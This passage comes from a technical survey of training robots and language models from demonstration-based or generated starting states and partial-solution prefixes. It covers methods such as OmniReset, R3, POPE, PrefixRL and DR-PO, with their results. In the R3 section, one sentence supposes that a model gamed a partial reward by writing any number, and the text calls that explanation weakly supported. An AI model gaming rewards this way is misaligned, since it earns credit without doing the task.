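A program can also construct starting states without anyone attempting the task. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, present such a system, OmniReset. The user specifies the object to move, its goal position and the area in which the robot works. OmniReset then generates four kinds of start:

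- The object lies somewhere on the table, with the gripper elsewhere.
- The object lies on the table, with the gripper at or close to a possible grasp.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, with the gripper touching it.

To create starting states near the goal, the program puts the object in its final position and dislodges it with small random forces, much as reverse curriculum generation works outwards from the goal. Neither a person nor the policy being trained has to reach any of these states. Training draws from them at random, without a schedule. The reward is mostly for success, with small additions for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards the goal.

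Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each received 100 successful demonstrations. One added behaviour cloning to ordinary training, one used DeepMimic's random starts and a reward for following the recording, and one selected demonstration states by success rate, as DemoStart does. These three methods made some progress on the easy versions of the tasks, in which the object began within a 2 cm square. In the hard versions, the object could begin anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area. OmniReset still reached high success rates on all six tasks, while the other methods performed poorly. When the task was to screw in a table leg, the other methods could often finish from near the goal but rarely from the beginning.

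One hundred recordings trace narrow paths through such a large area, the kind of mismatch that Resnick and colleagues illustrated with their binary tree. The result isn't direct evidence against DemoStart, because Yin and colleagues built their own version with a different learning algorithm, and the original handled randomly placed objects. OmniReset also needs many simulations running in parallel. With fewer, the policy learned to finish from near the goal but made little progress from further away.

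Drawing the generated states at random works poorly on harder tasks. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) builds on OmniReset and includes a task where a robot arm screws a nut onto a bolt through about six and a half turns. With about a million parallel simulations, the policy succeeded 6% of the time when trained from random starts and 70% when training favoured starts from which it succeeded about half the time. Under the settings used, a start from which the policy always or never succeeds comes up about a seventh as often as one from which it succeeds half the time. On the simpler task of inserting a rod into a hole, both ways of choosing starts reached about 98% success once enough simulations ran in parallel. Like the DemoStart ablation, this suggests that selecting starts matters most on hard tasks, whether or not the states come from people.

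OmniReset relies on a program that finds possible grasps, which is little help when a robot has to push or roll an object with its forearm. Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, use a mathematical solver instead. It picks at random which surfaces touch the object, picks a random arrangement s̄ of the robot and the object, and looks for the nearest state s that is physically possible:

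minimise ½‖s − s̄‖²

The solution must meet five conditions. No two things can overlap, the chosen surfaces must touch the object, and the contact forces must balance gravity. Each contact force must also push, not pull, and its sideways part can be at most μ times the part pressing straight in, where μ is the coefficient of friction.

In one test, a robot arm had to move a ball to a given position using any part of the arm. When Toussaint and colleagues generated starts and goals by dropping the ball at random in the simulator, the best version averaged 11% success. Using the solver's states for both raised the average to 53%. It rose to 93% with a reverse curriculum that chose states between a random start and the goal, first close to the goal and later further away. The same curriculum reached at most 29% when the starts came from random drops, so working backwards helped much more when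 the starting states covered many kinds of contact. Behaviour cloning from varied motion trajectories did not work in this setting.

### Impossible and incomplete states

A generated state may be physically impossible. If the gripper overlaps the object, for example, the simulator may fling them apart, which can make training unstable. OmniReset therefore checks each state for collisions and runs the simulator for a few steps to see whether everything settles. Matheron and colleagues had a similar problem in their mazes, where they drew starts from a small region around each point of a path. Some of these starts lay inside walls, so even a perfect policy couldn't succeed every time. Their algorithm had to move the start back even when some attempts failed.

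A recorded state avoids this problem only while the physics stays the same. Bauza and colleagues vary friction and mass during training to prepare the policy for a real robot, but they keep both fixed in episodes that begin from demonstration states. A grip that held at the original friction might slip at a lower one.

Some recordings also lack part of the state. Motion capture records poses but not velocities or the forces between a person's feet and the floor, so Peng and colleagues had to calculate joint velocities from the differences between successive frames. A recording made inside a simulator can include everything, and Bauza and colleagues save the full state at every step. Toussaint and colleagues need no recorded velocities, because their solver looks for states in which the object can rest. The solver therefore excludes moments in the middle of a throw or a fall, which a recording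 can include.

### From the simulator to the robot

On a physical robot, resets by hand could take far longer than training. Nair and colleagues estimate that learning to pick up a block and move it to a target takes about a million steps, or six hours of robot time. If each attempt lasts 50 steps, or one second, that is 20,000 attempts. If a person needed ten seconds (a figure assumed here for illustration) to restore a recorded position before each attempt, the resets would take about 56 hours. Restoring a block held in mid-air at a particular angle would take longer.

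DemoStart and OmniReset therefore use resets only in simulation. Each first trains a policy that receives the exact positions of the objects, then trains a camera-based policy to imitate it. The table shows how often these policies succeeded.

| System and task | Exact positions, simulation | Cameras, simulation | Cameras, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemoStart, lifting the plug | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97% |
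| DemoStart, inserting the plug | 99.6% | 99.0% | 64% |
| DemoStart, turning the cube | 99.9% | – | 97% |
| OmniReset, inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| OmniReset, screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| OmniReset, inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% |

DemoStart's policy had ten seconds to insert the plug in simulation but three minutes on the real robot, where it often needed many attempts. OmniReset's policy also relied on retrying, and inserted the peg with its first grasp in only 22% of the tests on a real robot.

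Both systems did much better than policies that imitated people operating the real robot. A policy trained to imitate more than 2,000 successful demonstrations on the real hand inserted the plug in 2% of tests. The six extra rewards that Bauza and colleagues designed led to 99.2% success in simulation, but a camera-based policy trained on the results succeeded 1% of the time on the robot. They attribute the drop to jerky movements, which are hard to imitate, and report that DemoStart's policies moved more smoothly and consistently.

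The quality of the simulation also limited the results. Without photorealistic images in training, DemoStart's success at inserting the real plug fell from 64% to 29%. With a single camera that wasn't on the robot's wrist, it fell to 17%. Yin and colleagues measured the friction and delays in their robot's joints and adjusted the simulator to match, which cut the typical error in joint angle from about seven degrees to under two. That was accurate enough for inserting the peg, but flipping a drawer into position is more sensitive to small errors. In simulation, their policy also learned to turn a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, which often failed on the real robot because the contact forces differed slightly.

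## How are language models trained from partly written solutions?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat this text as the state and the next token as the action. The environment only adds the chosen token to the end of the text. The first half of someone's solution is therefore a state the model could have reached by itself, however unlikely it was to write those words.

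Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* that language models are easy to reset, because the trainer only has to paste in the text so far.

Several recent methods put the prefix in the prompt, labelled as a partial solution, and the model then begins its answer. Qu and colleagues don't count this as a hard reset, because it relies on the model following an instruction to build on the prefix, and the model can still redo parts of it.

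Prefixes matter most for problems on which every attempt fails. When all the attempts in a group fail, GRPO, a common training algorithm, gives each an advantage of zero, so the group leaves the model unchanged. This happens often with small models. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model eight attempts at each of the 256 problems in a training batch, and all eight failed on nearly half of the problems.

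Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *QuestA* how many attempts a prefix can save. Suppose a model writes a correct first half once in a thousand attempts and, given that half, finishes correctly once in a thousand. It needs about a million attempts to get a reward from the original prompt, but only about a thousand, the square root of a million, when the first half is supplied. A prefix can also be too long, because the advantages are zero when every attempt in a group succeeds, just as they are when every attempt fails.

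### R3 and the steps of a demonstration

Xi and colleagues brought the reverse curriculum to language models in 2024 with a method they call R3. They cut each demonstration at its line breaks, or at even intervals where it had none, which usually gave five or six starting points. They formally describe the demonstrations as written by people, though for four of the eight tasks the worked reasoning came from an existing dataset. The main model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

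They first used the starts in order, from the end of the demonstration to the beginning, as Salimans and Chen had done in Montezuma's Revenge. Accuracy fell sharply whenever training moved to a harder stage. They then mixed all the starts from the outset. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and average accuracy across all eight tasks, which also include logic puzzles and reading comprehension.

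| Training | GSM8K | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning from the original prompt | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Then starts in reverse order | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| Then all starts mixed (R3) | 50.5% | 65.6% |

Every version began by copying the demonstrations, so the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the starts. Most of the gain in the average score came from mixing the starts, so the method worked best without the reverse schedule it is named after. Xi and colleagues suspect that, under that schedule, the model overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages and then lost what it had learned. Florensa and colleagues had guarded against the same kind of forgetting by keeping some starts from earlier rounds.

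Leaving the earliest starts, those furthest from the answer, out of training hurt performance most, while leaving out the ones nearest the answer had little effect. Three schemes that gave the model a larger reward for succeeding from an early start lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 63.8% to 60.0% or less. A fourth scheme, which gave a smaller reward for succeeding from an early start, lowered it to 59.9%.

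On GSM8K, Xi and colleagues also gave a reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer if it was a number. When they raised this reward to 0.3, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 45.4%, and they suggest that the model may have learned to write just any number. But accuracy fell about as far when they instead lowered the reward to 0.1 or removed it, so the drop isn't good evidence for that explanation.

Later work has adapted this idea. *IRIS* (Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses an R3-style curriculum for mathematics in English, Hindi and Marathi, with solution steps written by a larger Llama model.

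### POPE: prefixes from human solutions

Qu and colleagues wanted to train on problems that standard reinforcement learning can't use at all. They took problems from three collections and kept only those on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens for each attempt. Their method, POPE, then prepares each problem as follows:

1. It cuts the human-written solution at evenly spaced points and has the untrained model continue from each one.
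2. It keeps the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, it takes a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. It puts this prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and carry on from where it stops.
4. It trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems.

Each problem has the same prefix throughout training, so there is no reverse curriculum. Qu and colleagues keep the prefix short because if it solves most of the problem, the model can learn little that would help it when the prefix is absent.

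Training on guided attempts makes the unguided problems easier too, even though the model never trains on the human text. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that guided attempts teach the model to finish from certain promising states. To solve the unguided problem, it then only has to reach one of those states, or one close to it, rather than discover the whole solution. The improvement carries over more easily in reasoning models because they often restate and recheck earlier steps, which takes them back towards the beginning of the problem. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat anything from the prefix, less of the improvement carried over.

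They also tried remedies that required fewer resources. A bonus for varied output and a looser limit on the size of updates both made the model's writing increasingly random without making many more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts didn't help either, because a problem with no successes still earned no reward.

### Interference from easy problems

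Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems, an alternative that relies on skills carrying over to the hard ones, made the hard problems harder to learn. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where it already earns rewards while progress on the others stalls.

One experiment isolated the effect using one hard problem and one easy problem. Adding an unrelated easy problem made the model learn the hard one much more slowly than training on the hard problem alone. Adding a guided version of the hard problem sped learning up. The untrained model succeeded about equally often on the easy problem and the guided one, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. The effect depended on whether practice on the added problem helped the model solve the hard one.

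The main experiment used 256 hard problems, and some versions also included 256 or about 1,000 easy ones. The table shows success rates without guidance. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are American school mathematics competitions, and none of their problems were in the training set.

| Trained on | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
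| Nothing (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 77.3% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 81.4% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard and guided | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 82.6% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 82.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Hard, guided and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 83.9% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 83.8% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
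| Hard, guided and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 84.3% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

The model trained on the hard set, so the hard-set columns show how well it learned those problems. Prefixes helped most on this set when the training data also included easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems and no prefixes, pass@1 on the hard set fell to 2.2%, and adding prefixes brought it back to 14.0%.

On AIME, adding 1,000 easy problems raised pass@1 by about 12 points, and adding prefix guidance as well raised it by only another 0.1. Qu and colleagues note that the easy problems are similar in difficulty to the competition ones. On HMMT, which is usually considered harder, the guidance added 3.4 points to pass@1 and about 10 to pass@16. The evidence that practice from human prefixes helps with new problems therefore comes mainly from HMMT, which has only 30 problems.

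Fine-tuning the model to copy the same human solutions worked poorly. Training on the full solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard set and lowered the AIME score to 33.9%, well below the starting model's. Training on the human prefix followed by one of the model's own successful continuations did less damage, but reached only 5.1% on the hard set. Qu and colleagues think the reasoning style in people's written solutions differs too much from the model's, so copying it disrupts what the model could already do.

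### PrefixRL: prefixes from a model's own successes

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues took the prefixes from the model they were about to train, and they used no human solutions. They chose 1,000 problems on which a version of Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned to write out its reasoning, had failed all 512 attempts. They then kept sampling until they had one correct solution for each problem. A problem that the model solves 0.05% of the time needs 2,000 attempts on average, so collecting these prefixes took a lot of computation but no human time.

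They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave 3,000 guided problems, and trained on these together with the 1,000 original ones. Where a solution is cut can matter a great deal. On five problems they examined closely, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix contained a key idea, such as a useful lemma, and then rose sharply.

The update skips the tokens in the prefix, a step Setlur and colleagues call masking the gradients. Without masking, the update would also adjust the probability of text that the policy would almost never generate. Methods that train directly on such text have to correct for the mismatch, and one of them had noisier and less stable updates in this study.

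### Training only on guided problems

In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on guided problems, and it still got better at the original ones. Success rose first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix at all. When all the training prefixes were very long, improvement took more steps but was measurable by step 800. Their theorems don't explain this result, because the proofs require the original problems to be included in training. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so learning to finish a solution can also change how it begins one. A policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each state, couldn't improve this way because practice in one state would leave every other entry unchanged.

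They then tested what the prefix and the problem need to have in common. They trained the model on one hard problem with a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. When the same high-level strategy solved both, pass@4 reached 63% on the training problem and 60% on the one in the prompt, which the model was never asked to solve during training. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached 18% on that problem and improved results on the other only slightly. With an unrelated problem in the prompt, the results were about the same as with ordinary training. The experiment covers only three problems, but the result is consistent with Qu and colleagues' two-problem test, in which relatedness also mattered.

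### The compute-matched comparison

To make the comparison fair, Setlur and colleagues gave every method the same total computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. The strongest competing method trained the model to copy the same correct solutions and then used reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached that method's training reward with about half the computation. By the end, its accuracy on the original training problems was 45 percentage points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. PrefixRL saves computation partly because guided attempts have less left to write. The average training batch needed less than half as many new tokens as in standard training.

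PrefixRL raised Llama's pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. Setlur and colleagues describe these as improvements over standard training methods, but they don't specify in their discussion which method produced the lower figures. With equal computation, PrefixRL beat the strongest competing method by 12 points on AIME.

Prefixes written by Qwen worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own, which suggests that the prefix doesn't have to resemble the model's usual writing. This is weaker evidence about human prefixes, because both models write long chains of reasoning, while people's published solutions are usually short and polished. Qu and colleagues used human prefixes and Setlur and colleagues used machine-made ones, but they also used different problems and different ways of choosing where to cut the solutions, so their results can't show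 which source is better.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When All Rollouts Fail* that a model trained with prefixes comes to depend on text it could not have produced, and may struggle without it. Models trained with POPE and PrefixRL improved even when tested without prefixes, so the dependence can't be complete. In Wang and colleagues' alternative, only a second model sees the expert solution. When all the ordinary attempts have failed, the two models write a new attempt together, using only tokens that both rank highly. This produced a correct solution for up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. Their experiments include an older method that joins expert prefixes to the model's own continuations, but not POPE or PrefixRL.

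### Adjusting the length of the prefix

POPE and PrefixRL fix their prefixes before training. Other methods change the prefix length as the model improves, much as Salimans and Chen moved their reset point.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) gives each problem its own schedule. Its method, AdaBack, randomly chooses what share of the solution to reveal, at first from a range of 0% to 100%. If the average reward is too low, the next share must be higher than the current one. If the reward is high enough, the next share can be anywhere between zero and the current one. For example, if the model fails with 60% of the solution and then succeeds with 80%, the next share will be between 0% and 80%. With a small probability, the method reveals nothing, so that the model also practises under test conditions.

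The AdaBack paper uses a toy task to show when training from partly written solutions is needed. The model receives 16 bits and has to write 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second depends on the first, on the input and on the previous pair. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. If all but the last pair is supplied, the chance is one in two. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 learned the task with AdaBack in under 700 iterations. When it was instead trained to copy 1,024 solved examples and then trained with standard reinforcement learning, it learned only the format. With R3, which uses a mixture of starting points, it was still short of a full score after more than 16,000 iterations.

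On real mathematics problems, the gap between AdaBack and R3 was small, and which method did better depended on the dataset. With the same 1-billion-parameter model, R3 did better on GSM8K (41.5% to 39.2%), while AdaBack did better on MATH, a set of competition problems (9.1% to 7.8%), and on the harder DeepScaleR collection (9.0% to 6.6%). Amani and colleagues point out that GSM8K solutions have one step per line and are easy to cut cleanly, which suits R3. AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could solve nearly all the training problems after a few hundred iterations.

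BREAD, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives the model part of an expert solution only if all its attempts at the original problem fail. If any attempt succeeds, training uses those attempts as they are. Otherwise, BREAD splits the solution into ten parts and supplies the first half. It then supplies more if every attempt still fails, or less if every attempt succeeds, until some attempts succeed and others fail. The expert solutions may come from humans or a larger model.

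Over 300 training steps, BREAD needed the expert solution for 37% of the problems in NuminaMath-CoT, a large mathematics collection, and for 19% of those in the easier MATH. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 64.7% on NuminaMath-CoT with BREAD, compared with 53.7% when it learned to copy all the solutions and then trained with GRPO. On MATH, both methods reached about 84%. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on 400 problems that it had failed three times even after learning to copy solutions. Accuracy on 100 similar test problems rose clearly with BREAD but hardly at all with the other methods.

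Small models may have particular trouble copying the solutions of large ones. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, its MATH score fell from 49.4% to 40.8%. However, a 3-billion-parameter model got more answers right when its prompt included hints from such solutions, so it could apparently use reasoning that it couldn't reproduce.

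QuestA has the simplest schedule. Li and colleagues put the first 50% of a solution in the prompt, train until progress stops, and then do the same with 25%. The hints come from DeepSeek-R1's final solutions and leave out the exploratory reasoning before them. This training raised the scores of Nemotron-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned well, from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025 and from 31.6% to 41.7% on HMMT 2025. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they include any gains it would have made from more reinforcement learning without hints. In a separate comparison on hard problems, however, training progressed faster with hints than without them.

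QuestA never reaches the original start in training, which in theory leaves the beginning of a solution unpractised. The improvement on unguided tests is therefore another sign that what a model learns in later steps spreads to earlier ones. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Who wrote the solutions | What the model receives | Original problems in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | People, in its formal description | A mixture of five or six lengths | Included in the mixture |
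| AdaBack | Reference solutions from each dataset | A share that depends on past success | Occasionally, then more often |
| BREAD | People or a larger model | Nothing at first, then a searched length | Tried first every time |
| QuestA | DeepSeek-R1 | 50%, later 25% | None |
| POPE | People | One short prefix per problem | Half of the hard prompts |
| PrefixRL | The trained model or another model | Three prefixes of 40% to 80% | A quarter |

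Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models don't need an adaptive schedule, because they backtrack so much that even one fixed prefix exposes them to many earlier states. Amani and colleagues mostly tested models that write short answers without rechecking them. This difference could explain why both groups got good results with opposite designs, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

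### Preference training from dataset states

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check. For a summary or a piece of advice, trainers usually collect human preferences instead. People compare pairs of texts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer text B to text A is

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

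Here r is the reward model's score. If B scores one point more than A, the formula predicts that people will prefer B about 73% of the time.

Standard preference training then sets the comparison data aside and has the policy write complete texts from the original prompts. Chang and colleagues start the policy partway through existing texts. Their algorithm, DR-PO, begins with a fine-tuned model and a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and repeats four steps:

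1. It picks a text at random from a dataset, and a random position in that text.
2. It gives the policy everything up to that position and lets it write the rest.
3. It scores the result with the reward model. It can also subtract a penalty based on ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), which is positive when the policy π is more likely than the fine-tuned model π₀ to choose token a after text s.
4. It updates the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm.

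In the formal description, the fine-tuned model wrote the texts and people only judged some of them, so the starting points are machine-made, even though the data is often called human feedback.

A reward model scores every text, so training doesn't stall in the same way as it does on hard mathematics. But the scores are reliable only for texts like those that people compared. Starting from the dataset and penalising large departures from the fine-tuned model both keep the policy's output close to such texts. Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy does about as well as any policy whose behaviour the dataset covers.

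On TL;DR, a standard summarisation dataset, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to those from PPO and from DPO, a method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 also preferred DR-PO's summaries when the same policies summarised news articles without further training, which suggests that the resets hadn't made the policy too dependent on its training texts. DR-PO also beat both methods on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, at three model sizes, and needed no more computation or memory than PPO. Because GPT-4 was the judge, these results are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

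### Agents that act in an environment

When a language model operates a website or moves through a simulated house, the text no longer contains the whole state. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) train such agents starting from points along a record of each task. The record must end in success, but it can come from any source.

They describe progress in terms of a capability region, the set of situations from which the current policy completes the task reliably:

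C = {c : p(c) ≥ η}.

Here c is everything the agent has seen and done so far, p(c) is its chance of finishing from there, and η is a threshold such as 80%. Training from near the end of the record creates a small region around the goal that the agent can already handle. Each time the starting point moves back, it lands just outside this region. The agent may still be 30 actions from the goal but only three from a situation it can handle.

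Du and colleagues use this to give separate credit for getting into the region and for finishing from inside it. From one start, the agent makes eight short attempts of a few actions each. The system groups the attempts that end in the same situation and plays each distinct situation to the end twice. Suppose six attempts reach A, where one of the two continuations succeeds, and two reach B, where both continuations succeed. The average success rate over the eight attempts is (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/8 = 0.625. The actions that led to B get an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and those that led to A get 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. The two continuations from A are compared with each other, so the successful one gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. Those from B both get zero because both succeeded.

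In the reverse stage, the start moves back along the record whenever the agent succeeds often enough, until the agent can solve most training tasks from the original start. By then its attempts have become less varied. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average number of distinct situations reached in eight attempts fell from 4.1 to 2.2. The forward stage therefore begins at the original start and lets the agent's own attempts run for longer before they branch, so that it practises in situations that are not in the record. The average rose to 6.7 and later settled at 4.9.

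The table shows success rates on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same situation across different attempts, and CRPS is an earlier method that restarts from points along successful records.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
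|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| CRPS | 83.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 74.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| Reverse, then forward | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

Du and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers. Their own error estimates come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The gaps on WebShop are large enough that this may not matter much, but some on ALFWorld are only a few points.

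They also tested the smaller model on WebShop with parts of the method removed. The reverse stage alone, with ordinary credit for the whole attempt, reached 68.8%. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%, and assigning credit separately to the two parts of an attempt raised it to 80.2%. Restarting along a successful record accounts for about half of the improvement over GRPO, if the published GRPO figure is a fair baseline.

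The branching takes less work than one might expect, because attempts in the reverse stage start near the goal, are short, and reach few distinct situations that need continuations. With the same number of actions in the environment, the method had higher success rates during training than the competing methods. But if every continuation fails, both kinds of credit are zero and learning stalls, as in mathematics.

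The method also needs an environment it can restore, because it has to play out each situation twice from exactly the same point. A simulated shop can return to the same page with the same basket, but on a live website, an order placed in the first continuation would still exist when the second began.

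## Which inductive biases does a human start impart?

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning system more likely to learn one policy than another that would earn as much reward or more. A demonstration reset doesn't change the reward, so the biases it creates come from where the agent practises and what information it has when it begins. A person shapes both through the route they take and where they stop. Recordings made by programs have the same effects, and much of the evidence comes from them.

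### Practice near the recorded path

An agent that starts from points along a recording gets most of its experience close to that recording. It may then play well there but badly a few steps away. The mismatch coefficient describes the same problem in theoretical terms, because it grows when training rarely starts in states that a good policy visits.

When Salimans and Chen made their trained Montezuma's Revenge agent wait for up to 30 steps before it could move, most attempts still matched the demonstration's 71,500 points. When they gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at every frame, the score fell from 74,500 to an average of 10,000. With random actions 1% of the time, it fell to 8,400. A wait at the beginning changes the timing of the traps but leaves the character on the familiar route, whereas random actions keep pushing it off that route.

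Part of the drop occurs because one wrong step in the game can be fatal. Salimans and Chen report, from informal observation, that such disturbances also lower human scores, though by less. An agent trained from the original start without disturbances would probably be fragile too. The recording mainly determines which states the agent has practised well. Repeating actions at random during training widens that range of states, and doing so largely fixed the same weakness in Go-Explore's networks.

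More recordings also help if they are varied enough. Resnick and colleagues trained an agent on 100 Pommerman maps, and it won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new maps. A player no better than its three opponents would win about 250. The agent's win rate ranged from 18% on one map to 85% on another. In their maze experiments, however, no training method produced an agent that could solve new mazes, and they suspect that they trained on too few mazes.

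### The demonstrated ending comes first

In a reverse curriculum, the agent learns the end of the demonstration before it has tried any alternative. It learns to assign a high value to the states along that ending. When it later reaches a fork, one branch leads to states from which it has already learned to finish.

Resnick and colleagues, for example, expect Backplay to miss a shortcut in the third of their paper's three mazes. The recorded path runs through a basin, and shortcuts on either side of the maze avoid the basin. They still expect Backplay to improve on the demonstration. Both are predictions, because they did not train agents in this maze.

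A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a demonstration reaches the goal in 12 steps, but after the second step the agent could instead take a shortcut that reaches it in 6 more, for a total of 8. Every state offers two actions. At the fork, each action leads down a different route. Everywhere else, one action continues along the route and the other ends the attempt.

The recording has 12 possible starting states: the original start and the states after steps 1 to 11. Two lie before the fork, one is the fork itself, and nine lie beyond it. If the trainer draws from all 12 uniformly, the agent has already missed the turn in three quarters of the episodes. A schedule that moves the starting state back one step at a time goes through all nine later states before the agent first sees the fork. The table gives the chance of success by each route if the agent guesses wherever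 it hasn't practised.

| Start of the episode | What the agent has learned | By the shortcut | By the demonstrated route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original start | Nothing | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4,096 |
| The fork | Nothing | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The fork | The last nine steps of the demonstration | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2 |

An agent that begins at the original start is 16 times more likely to find the shortcut first. An agent trained backwards succeeds by the long route 32 times for every success by the shortcut. It fails 31 of every 32 times it turns into the shortcut, so training makes it turn there less often. Once it turns there in only 1% of attempts, it completes the shortcut about once in 3,200 attempts. Under the reward from the Backplay mazes, which subtracts 0.03 for each move, success by the shortcut earns only 0.12 more than success by the long route.

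Starting from the beginning works better here because 8 correct guesses in a row are not very rare. If both routes were ten times as long, an agent guessing from the beginning would in practice never reach the goal, but the agent trained backwards would at least learn the long route.

When Resnick and colleagues trained agents in mazes, Backplay often improved on inefficient demonstrations. But they had made the demonstrations inefficient by adding random moves to a path-finding program, which scatters small detours along the route. An agent can probably skip a small detour without going far from states it knows. A shortcut that leaves the route early and stays away from it is harder to find.

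Resnick and colleagues expect reverse curriculum generation to do better than Backplay in the third maze, because its random walks from the goal would have a good chance of finding the shortcut on the left. That method also works backwards but uses no recording, and it would probably avoid the bias towards the basin. The bias therefore comes from following one recording backwards.

Mixing in original starts from the beginning of training lets the agent try the shortcut earlier. In the example this helps only a little, because the agent learns the last few steps of the demonstration much faster than it finds the shortcut. A second demonstration that takes the shortcut would remove the problem. A forward stage, like the one Du and colleagues added for web agents, can also help, because the agent explores from the original start again once it has a route that works.

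### A start without its history

A reset restores the state of the game but not what the agent would remember if it had played up to that point. This favours policies that react to the current screen over policies that use earlier events. This bias does no harm if the screen shows everything the agent needs.

In Pitfall, it is often hard to tell from the screen which room the agent is in, because the game reuses room designs. Ecoffet and colleagues show two rooms from one of their routes that look almost identical. Each has a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion, but the route crosses one room from right to left and the other from left to right. The agent could identify the room from the score and the clock at the top of the screen, but these are small and change constantly, and in practice the network didn't seem to make enough use of them.

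The network's recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next, so in principle it could have kept track of the rooms the agent had passed through. But when an episode starts in the middle of a route, the network has no information about earlier rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this may be why training failed on their longest routes. These lasted 18,000 decisions, or about 20 minutes of play, and the best in each search averaged 70,264 points. In five attempts, each with a single route, the agent never worked its way back to the original start.

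Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded with shorter routes. They cut the routes to at most 9,000 decisions, picked the best, and ended each one at its last reward. However, each network trained on these learned from four routes at once, and the group didn't have time to try several full-length routes together. The shorter routes may have worked because there was less to remember, because each network learned from more of them, or because a shorter task is easier.

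Before each episode, Salimans and Chen feed the network enough recorded steps to cover its effective memory. This partly restores the missing history, because the agent gets what it would have seen in the last moments but not a room it passed ten minutes earlier. The restored memory also comes from the demonstrator's play, whereas in a complete game the agent would have to rely on memories of its own actions.

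Episodes that begin at the original start include the whole history. In their 2021 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues trained on ten routes and an eleventh, "virtual" demonstration, which was the original start. Their Pitfall networks came close to the game's maximum score of 112,000. They also added self-imitation, which trains a network to repeat successful trajectories, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra start alone.

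This problem affects language models less, because the prefix is the history. But a person's written solution usually leaves out abandoned attempts, so a model that continues from it has no record of which approaches have already failed.

### Dependence on the prefix

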